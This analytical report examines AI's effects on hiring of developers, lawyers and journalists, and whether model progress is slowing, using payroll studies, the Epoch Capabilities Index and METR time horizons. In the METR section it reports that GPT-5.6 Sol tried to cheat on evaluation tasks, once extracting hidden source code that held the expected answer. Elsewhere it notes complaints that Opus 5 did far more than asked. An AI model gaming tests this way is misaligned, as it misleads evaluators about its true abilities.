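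In the ADP data, the pay of software developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than that of older developers after ChatGPT's release, though the difference has since narrowed. This may not mean beginners are better off, because their average pay would rise if firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid ones, even if nobody got a raise.

The payroll study can show very little about lawyers. Americans usually finish law school at 25 or later, so hardly any new lawyers belong to the age group with the 19% gap. The study also classifies lawyers as relatively unexposed to AI, which is hard to reconcile with how well current models do legal research. Those ratings come from GPT-4, a much weaker model. If AI has already reduced the hiring of young lawyers, the loss would probably appear in the study's comparison group and make the measured gap smaller.

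Changes in legal hiring also take a long time to appear. Large US law firms usually pick new associates from students who spent a summer there a year earlier, and they choose those students well in advance. For many associates who started in autumn 2026, firms made that choice in 2024, when models were far worse at legal work. A firm that decides this year to halve its associate hiring may not have a noticeably smaller starting class until 2028.

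The French study rates journalists, translators and interpreters among the most exposed occupations. But newspapers were shrinking long before a model could write a usable article. Newsroom employment at US newspapers fell from about 71,000 in 2008 to 31,000 in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center, as advertisers moved to websites such as Google and Facebook. A further decline after 2022 would therefore not be evidence that AI was the cause.

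Some reporters may also have lost their jobs because AI search summaries reduced traffic to publishers' sites. A researcher could test this by comparing newspapers that depend heavily on Google with similar ones whose readers come to them directly, before and after the summaries appeared. If newsrooms shrank faster in the first group, lost traffic would be a likely reason. Identifying jobs cut because a model writes the articles would require a separate comparison.

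### When an employer blames AI

Some employers say AI has changed how many people they need. The chief executives of Shopify and Duolingo have told managers to consider AI before hiring a person, and the global chairman of the accounting firm PwC said it dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026 because of AI, according to Gizmodo.

Managers who cut jobs have reasons to blame AI even when it isn't the cause. Investors may prefer to hear that a company has become more efficient than that it hired too many people or is losing customers. DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, found that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mostly in finance and IT, but that firms sometimes cite AI to hide other reasons. Companies that sell AI have a further incentive, because attributing job cuts to AI can help advertise their product.

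A law firm whose clients worry about confidentiality, or a newspaper whose readers dislike AI writing, may instead blame the economy for layoffs that AI caused. So a count of layoffs that employers attribute to AI could be too high or too low.

Outsiders could check such a claim by looking at what the company did before and after the layoffs. If AI replaced the workers, the team should have been using it heavily beforehand and should still be producing about the same amount a year later. If the company advertises the same jobs again, moves them abroad or drops the product, AI was probably not the main reason for the layoffs.

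Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites a Statistics Canada finding that almost 90% of firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention suggestive evidence of more frequent layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California, so AI may be affecting layoffs as well as hiring.

### Do enough people use AI for large effects?

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in December 2026. A Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026 found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

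In a survey from early 2026, about two thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The American figure is much lower, partly because it includes many very small businesses. Of the French firms that used AI, 31% said they had already seen productivity gains.

As a rough estimate, if the 16% of Americans who use AI every day get a quarter more done because of it, and everyone else gains nothing, average output per worker would rise by 4%. If customers bought no more than before, employers would need roughly 4% fewer people. Spread over three or four years, that loss would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary slowdown, so stable total employment is weak evidence that AI replaces nobody.

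Economy-wide averages also hide the industries that use AI most. More than 60% of American computing and publishing firms use AI, according to the Census Bureau figures, so there could be large effects on developers or journalists even though most of the economy has hardly changed. If employment stayed the same for several more years at firms where AI already writes most of the code, that would be quite good evidence that writing code was never what limited the number of developers.

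### Jobs that nobody lost

The payroll data end in June 2026 and the French data in March, so neither covers what employers have done with the models released since then. They also miss part of the labour market. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main analysis covers only full-time employees of firms that existed throughout the period. It leaves out freelance writers who lose clients, and new software companies that start with five people and AI agents where they would once have needed twenty people. The results were similar when the team added firms that had opened or closed, but few of ADP's customers are very small businesses.

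Jobs that a firm never creates are even harder to count. If a law firm planned to hire ten trainees but hires seven, it has dismissed nobody, and its total employment may even have grown. The three people it would have hired may find other work and never learn that the jobs were planned.

AI has made job advertisements a less reliable measure of whether employers are replacing workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that employers may post more advertisements with less intention of hiring, because a model can write one in seconds. Companies' internal hiring plans would be much more useful, but outsiders rarely get to see them. With those plans, a researcher could compare what managers asked for with what they got, and see how they explained the difference.

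## Are the gains from one model release to the next getting smaller?

Gains from one release to the next are much smaller now than the leap to GPT-4 in March 2023, but they haven't shrunk since early 2025, and a recent one, in November 2026, was large. The popular view that the big leaps are over and each release adds less than the one before is therefore half right. How many people firms hire over the next few years will depend partly on how much the models improve.

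### From GPT-5's launch to the complaints of 2026

The claim that gains are getting smaller became popular in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-4 was almost two and a half years old by then, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had compared the new model to an expert with a PhD. Many users expected another leap, but GPT-5 seemed only slightly better than o3, OpenAI's strongest model until that summer, and colder than GPT-4o, which they were used to chatting with. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked whether AI might not get much better than this.

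In 2026, few people say that progress has stopped, but they more often complain that the gains are small. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the jumps between leading models as faster but smaller than those of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, reports that a noticeable number of developers went back from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 because they considered the new model a downgrade. Even people who admire the newest models partly agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, because for most purposes it isn't appreciably better than Opus 5.5.

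There is a good case that gains between releases are getting smaller. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in around the bottom tenth. That difference was obvious without a careful study. The leading models have since become so similar that researchers need statistics to rank them.

### Putting every model on one scale

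Models released years apart are hard to compare because hardly any tests are useful for both. An exam that was hard for GPT-3.5 is trivial for Fable 5.2, and GPT-3.5 would score close to zero on the tests that today's developers care about. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks, 41 in the version Epoch AI described in June 2026.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assume that a model's score is:

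score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve.

This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scored 73% on an easy test, model B scored 27% on a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. A third model took both tests and scored 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. On the logistic curve, a model that scores 88% is two units above the test's difficulty, and one that scores 50% is level with it, so the hard test is two units harder than the easy one. Model A's 73% puts it one unit above the easy test, and model B's 27% puts it one unit below the hard test, so the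 two models are equally capable.

No set of abilities, difficulties and slopes matches real data exactly, so a computer searches for the set that comes closest to all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch now leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results.

The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would change nothing, nor would doubling them all and halving the slopes, so the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose ability was 1.81 on the original scale, scores 130 and GPT-5, whose ability was 2.65, scores 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model that scores 150 is not 15% better than one that scores 130, just as 30 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 15.

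The index helps explain why GPT-5 disappointed people. GPT-5 scored 2.5 points more than the previous leader, o3-pro, released two months earlier. But it scored about 21 points more than the 2024 versions of GPT-4o, and 24 more than the original GPT-4. A daily user of o3 therefore had much less reason to be impressed than someone who hadn't used an AI model since 2023.

### The record-holders since GPT-5

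Epoch recalculates the whole index when new results come in, so a model's score can shift even if nobody has tested it again. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it was two points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. By September, the lead had shrunk to 0.8. Steps are therefore only meaningful within one version of the index. The ones below all come from the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026:

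| Record-holder | Release date | ECI score | Step | Days since the last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | +2.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | +0.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | +2.8 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | +2.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | +1.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | +2.3 | 28 |
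| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | +3.2 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | +0.8 | 47 |

The gains from one release to the next vary in size without any clear trend. Many are also too small to be reliable on their own. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro and from 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5, so the two models could easily be in the wrong order. The total rise of 12.5 points in ten months is much more certain than any single gain within it.

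Anthropic released a stronger model, Fable 5.1, on September 1, and OpenAI released another, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. Astra therefore leads Fable 5.1 by two points on Lee's scores. Sol had 161.1 in the data behind the table, so Lee's scores may be about a point too high to add to the table.

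In November, Epoch changed its statistical method, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new method lets Epoch estimate how likely one model is to be better than another. For instance, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5.

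They report that Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a new record of 174, up from Astra's 169. This five-point gain is larger than any in the table. Using Astra's earlier score of 166 would give a gain of eight points, an overstatement of 60%. Bogaart and colleagues say that Fable 5.2 is above the trend for earlier reasoning models, but rightly point out that it's only one data point. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra had joined Fable 5.2 in the top two places, according to Hong.

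Whether the steps seem to be shrinking depends heavily on where one starts counting. In the September data, the average steps between record-holders were:

| Period | Number of steps | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2023 to June 2024) | 4 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 (June to December 2024) | 2 | 6.3 |
| o1 to GPT-5 (December 2024 to August 2025) | 4 | 1.8 |
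| GPT-5 to Fable 5 (August 2025 to June 2026) | 7 | 1.8 |

The trend in gains between releases depends on the starting point. The gains fall from more than six points to about two when counted from the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, but rise from one point to two when counted from just after GPT-4. The average gain was the same before and after GPT-5's disappointing launch. These averages cover few releases, so one unusual model can change them noticeably, but it is hard to find a steady decline.

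GPT-4 is the best evidence for the critics. It scored 13 points higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model most ChatGPT users knew at the time, and no release since then has improved on its predecessor by nearly as much.

### More releases, smaller steps

GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The second-longest lead, by o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder reports that the lead had changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

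Small margins between successive leaders don't necessarily mean that gains between releases are shrinking. GPT-4 led for a long time mostly because its rivals were behind. Another company took a year to catch up, and Claude 3 Opus then overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points. Several companies now have models of similar quality, and any of them can take the lead with its next release.

The gain per release also depends on how many releases there are. Epoch AI has estimated that the best models improved by about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about 8 points a year before. If companies spread those 15 points over two record-setting releases, each adds 7.5 points on average, compared with about 1.9 if they spread them over eight. The best model at the end of the year is equally good either way, but with eight releases customers get some of the improvement sooner.

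The average gain per release can shrink while progress speeds up. If models gain 8 points in a year with two releases, the average gain is 4 points. If they gain 15 points the next year over eight releases, the average falls to about 1.9 points, although the models improve almost twice as fast. Between GPT-5 and Fable 5, the seven gains averaged only 1.8 points, but the models improved at a rate of 14.9 points a year.

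One way to avoid this problem is to compare whole generations. Epoch AI did this with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon grew 36-fold in the 33 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second increase was smaller but also took less time. The increases amount to about 5.2 and 4.6 doublings, so the time horizon doubled roughly every six months in both periods. Epoch considers both increases consistent with the long-term trend.

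The gain shrank again with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 16 points more than GPT-5, compared with the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But OpenAI took only 13 months to make the smaller gain and 29 months to make the larger one.

Generations aren't a very reliable measure of progress either, because a company can name a model whatever it likes. OpenAI could have used the name GPT-5 for o3, which came out in April 2025. People might have received GPT-5 more warmly, because they would have compared it with older models, even though the models themselves would have been the same.

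### What a test near 100% can't show

Most people never look at the ECI. They see a company's launch page, with a row of benchmark scores for the new model and the old one. Those scores can make steady progress look like a slowdown, because a model can't score more than 100%. On the logistic curve that Epoch uses, equal steps of ability have very unequal effects:

| Ability above the test's difficulty | Score | Gain in percentage points | One mistake in every |
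|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 50% | – | 2 tasks |
| 1 step | 73% | 23 | 4 tasks |
| 2 steps | 88% | 15 | 8 tasks |
| 3 steps | 95% | 7 | 21 tasks |
| 4 steps | 98% | 3 | 56 tasks |

The fourth step leaves fewer than half as many mistakes to find and fix, even though the scores alone make progress look as if it has nearly stopped. On a very hard test, the same steady progress looks like an acceleration, as the model's score rises from 2% to 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%.

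The best models score at or near the maximum on several tests that researchers designed to be hard. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a mathematics benchmark), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games) and 100% on ExploitBench (a cybersecurity test). A successor could be far better at mathematics but raise the FrontierMath score by at most two points. The same thing happened with earlier models. By the time GPT-5 came out, o3 had reached 93% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, so neither test could show how much better GPT-5 was than GPT-4.

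Some of these scores also depend on the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for Astra with the standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. With a scaffold that preserves its earlier reasoning between requests, Astra reached 99.9% at a lower cost. That 37-point gap is larger than most differences between successive releases. If a company introduces a new model and a better scaffold on the same day, readers can easily attribute the whole gain to the model.

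Saturation affects the ECI much less than it affects any single test, because harder benchmarks can still separate models after the easier ones have stopped doing so. Perfect scores are still a problem, though. The logistic curve reaches 100% only at infinite ability, so a perfect score has to be counted as something slightly lower, and the result depends on the value chosen. On the curve in the table, a score of 99% would put a model 4.6 steps above the test's difficulty, while 99.9% would put it 6.9 steps above. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, a blog post by Tim H (2026), describes this problem in the November version. Other benchmarks reduce the effect on a model's overall score, but as top models approach 100% on more tests, the measured gaps between them may depend more on technical choices like this one.

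### Smaller on which scale?

A more basic objection is that AI ability has no natural unit like the metre, so people may not agree on whether one gain is smaller than another. Epoch intends ten points on the ECI to mean the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. A curve that flattened more gradually near the top might fit the results about as well, and it would make the steps between the strongest models larger.

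Researchers mostly design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the index partly reflects what researchers find interesting and difficult at the time. Training models on tasks similar to a benchmark's can also inflate their scores, as may have happened with GDPval.

Epoch warns that other things people care about needn't rise linearly with the ECI. When it launched the index, each five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If a model scoring 150 had a time horizon of one hour and this relationship continued to hold, models scoring 155, 160, 165 and 170 would have time horizons of 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours.

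Those models improve by the same five points each time. Measured in hours, the gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so progress is accelerating. On a benchmark where five points equal one step in the table above, the gains are 23, 15, 7 and 3 percentage points, so progress is slowing down. All three descriptions are accurate, and each can be supported with a graph.

If one model beats another on nearly all tests, it is almost certainly better, whatever the scale. The objection applies to claims about *how much* better it is, including the claim that gains are getting smaller. People who make that claim need to say what they are measuring and why it matters more than the alternatives. For an employer, the number of tasks a worker no longer has to do is a better measure than points on an index. By that measure, Fable 5 was a big step, since it completed almost twice as many of the Remote Labor Index's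 freelance projects as Opus 4.8, though with a larger budget.

### Leaps that users noticed

Fable 5 shows how an index and a user's experience can differ. It set the record by just 0.8 points in the September data. Yet Jozefiak, who runs a personal agent on Anthropic's models, calls it one of only three truly impressive releases in a year. He found that it had broader knowledge, was better at finding the right detail in a long text, and needed fewer corrections. The other two were Opus 4.6 in February and GPT-6 Astra in September.

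The main reason is probably that people compare a new model with the one they were using, which may not have been the best in the world. Opus 4.6 scored five points more than Opus 4.5 but never held the record, because GPT-5.2 Pro was 0.1 points ahead of it. Fable 5 scored 4.8 points more than Opus 4.8, which had come out 12 days earlier. In Lee's figures, Astra scored four points more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

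Companies also choose which models the public can use. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software vulnerabilities by itself, but gave only selected partners access. Fable 5 was the first model in that class available to everyone. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to the public in April, Fable 5 would probably have seemed like a smaller improvement in June.

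The size of the gain also depends on the work a person does. LeoDex reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, while GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. A developer who switched from GPT-5.5 to Fable 5 could reasonably have felt a large improvement, even though the two companies' best models were almost level on the index. According to Lee, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, three points less than Fable 5.1, so the new leader was a step backwards for some developers.

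A higher score doesn't guarantee that a model is more pleasant to use, either. Opus 5 scored 3.9 points more than Opus 4.8, but developers who went back to Opus 4.8 complained that Opus 5 treated every small issue as a crisis that needed a thousand lines of code. Jozefiak tried both and found the older model better for some work. Benchmarks mostly reward a model for solving the problem, and few penalise it for doing far more than anyone asked.

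Everyday tasks can become saturated, just as benchmarks can. If someone mainly asks for polite emails and summaries of short reports, and the old model already got 98% of them right, even a much better model will seem about the same. This fits Mowshowitz's view that Fable 5.2 stands out only on difficult tasks, even though its five-point step was the largest in nearly two years. Most people mostly make ordinary requests, so many will sincerely report that progress has stalled even as the models get better at harder tasks that they don't request.

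For some customers, a lower price matters more than a higher score. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score on the firm's own index at about 15% of the cost per task. Astra was then less than three months old. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released at about the same time, scored only slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon but cost about 17% less per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Neither Sol nor Neon would appear on a chart of record scores.

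## Has progress per year slowed, and does it reach work that is hard to check?

Progress per year hasn't slowed. On tasks whose answers a computer can check, the best models have improved faster since 2024 than they did before, and at least one developer's progress may have sped up again in the past year. Models have also improved at work that calls for judgment, but the evidence for this is much thinner, and they still do worse than people in METR's tests.

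### Timing people to measure a model

Much of the argument about pace rests on METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures them. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded (a geometric mean, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average). The agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate. One way to write the curve is:

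success rate = σ(β(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same logistic function that the ECI uses. *H* is the time horizon, the task length at which the bracket equals zero and the success rate is 50%.

A model with a horizon of eight hours and a β of 0.6 would succeed on 86% of one-hour tasks, 65% of four-hour tasks and 35% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks of about an hour and a half or less, so an employer should expect reliable work only on tasks much shorter than eight hours.

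An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every eight-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

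### Ten times longer in a year

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year. The seven-month doubling time METR published in March 2025 means growth of a little more than threefold a year. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

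*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that The Information described the tasks as taking a person about a work week. Twenty-seven hours is closer to three and a half working days. The people METR times are new to the project, so someone who already knows it could need much less time. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) cites a comparison on METR's own code in which METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the outsiders. If that ratio held for a 27-hour task, an insider would need 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

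METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR released in January 2026, had 228 tasks, and only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. The times for five of those 31 came from people doing the tasks, and METR estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that when Opus 4.6 came out in February, its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

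The doubling time also depends on the starting year. In the January version, it was 197 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The November figure works out to about 110 days. That is much shorter than the long-run doubling time, but it doesn't show that the growth of horizons sped up further during 2026.

Cheating makes individual results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Small statistical choices also now matter more. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed those of older models less.

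### Would better timings change the trend?

Witkin thinks the whole graph "cannot be saved". METR had roughly three successful timings per task, mostly from people it found through its employees' professional network. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed, but Witkin thinks most people would still have earned more by working slowly. At least a third of the older tasks from METR's main collection also had public solutions that models may have seen in training.

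These are serious objections to the number of hours. They matter less for whether progress is slowing, because an error that made every task look three times as long would leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin replies that the error probably isn't the same for every task. An expert might save much more time on a long task than on a short one, in which case METR overstates the length of long tasks most and therefore overstates growth.

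*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much the uncertainty in the human timings matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves changed more. Accounting for people who had tried a task and failed raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people multiplied or divided them by 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

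METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test for and that might change the doubling time. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would be understating the growth, which is the opposite of Witkin's worry.

Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and the best models reached about an hour two years later, so much of that 17-fold rise was in the easier range. The next 27-fold rise, from one hour to 27 hours, was in the harder range and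 took about 20 months. The tasks changed in between, but if Fithian is right, a steady doubling time would mean that progress had sped up somewhat.

### Eight curves and four measures

METR's tasks are mostly software, so they can't show whether models are improving faster in general. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, looked at METR's horizons alongside three other measures: the ECI, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each, where *y* is the score and *t* is time in years:

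| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Piecewise line | One line with at most one break | The pace may change once |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
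| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | The score becomes infinite on a particular date |

For time horizons, *y* is the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with the scores of the following six months. Then it added the next model and repeated this. Companies that release models more often could seem to be making faster progress, so Epoch AI also ran the analysis on daily scores instead of releases and reached the same conclusions.

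Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data are good evidence of a speedup but can't establish its exact size.

Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. In this test, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch AI thinks recent training may have neglected such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a change of pace.

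Epoch AI warns against reading too much into the other three measures. They mostly cover programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately targeted and where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easier. They don't show that legal advice has been improving two or three times as fast as in 2023.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Epoch AI used the scores of public models, while METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

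The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR took no payment, so its judgment deserves more trust than a company's statement about itself, but the published numbers alone are a fairly weak basis for a claim this large.

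The public ECI shows much less than a doubling over the same period. The best public models improved by about 15 points a year from April 2024 until Fable 5. Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, 15 months after GPT-5. If Epoch AI's new method left GPT-5 at 150, the gain since GPT-5 is about 19 points a year, roughly a quarter faster than before. METR's own estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers.

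Part of the difference probably comes from comparing one company with the whole field. Suppose the best public models gain 15 points in each of two years. A company that starts level with them but gains only 10 points in the first year has to gain 20 in the second to catch up, so its pace doubles while the field's stays the same. Anthropic didn't hold the public record at any time between GPT-5's release and Fable 5's, so some of its acceleration could be catching up.

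Estimates of the pace of progress also depend on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. That reading is much harder to defend when the company's internal models are included. Companies have these models well before customers do. For example, METR (2026) had recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's release.

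METR gives two more possible reasons for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case the 1.4 could be too low.

The public ECI had also already sped up in spring 2024, about when METR's comparison period begins, so METR is comparing Anthropic's past year with a period that was fast by historical standards. Even 1.4 times that pace would be a further speedup.

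### Tasks that no program can grade

For its November update, METR added tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

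Models are getting better at designing tests. METR rated models from a year ago "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Yet a design could be above the bar without being useful to anyone, perhaps because the best ones were competent but not worth running. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, so the bar itself may be open to interpretation.

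This scale is too coarse to yield a doubling time. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain hard to establish. It could therefore take years to find out whether models' judgment is improving as fast as their coding.

METR (2026) saw a related weakness in June. Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Mistakes like these can make the work useless even if every later step is done correctly.

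Companies' internal data are another reason for doubt. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such data with the METR horizons predicted from the same models' ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as those Google measured.

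Some of that gap may come from whose working time each estimate uses. If OpenAI's figures assume staff who know the project, and they work 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's outsiders, only a two- to sevenfold gap would remain. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, and a constant difference in how fast people work can't explain that slower growth.

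In law, the gains so far look uneven, as one would expect from METR's results. The best strict score on the lawyers' tasks in APEX-Agents nearly tripled within a year, while the top score on RedlineBench, where a model must decide which clauses are worth fighting over, hardly moved. The set-ups may not have been the same each time, so the contrast is only suggestive. But it fits the example of the supply agreement from the lawyer's working day, where a model may get better at finding every unusual clause without getting better at advising the client to give way on liability.

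Grading an argument is also similar to reviewing an associate's memo, as a partner does, or weighing a reporter's evidence, as an editor does. If three people say the councillor's brother stood to profit from closing the pool, the editor has to decide whether they know this independently or all heard it from the same neighbour. Models that grade philosophical arguments worse than people do may also be poor at this, although a philosophical argument is very different from a planning dispute. METR's two tests can't show whether models are getting better at interviewing, because neither involves a person who is reluctant to answer.

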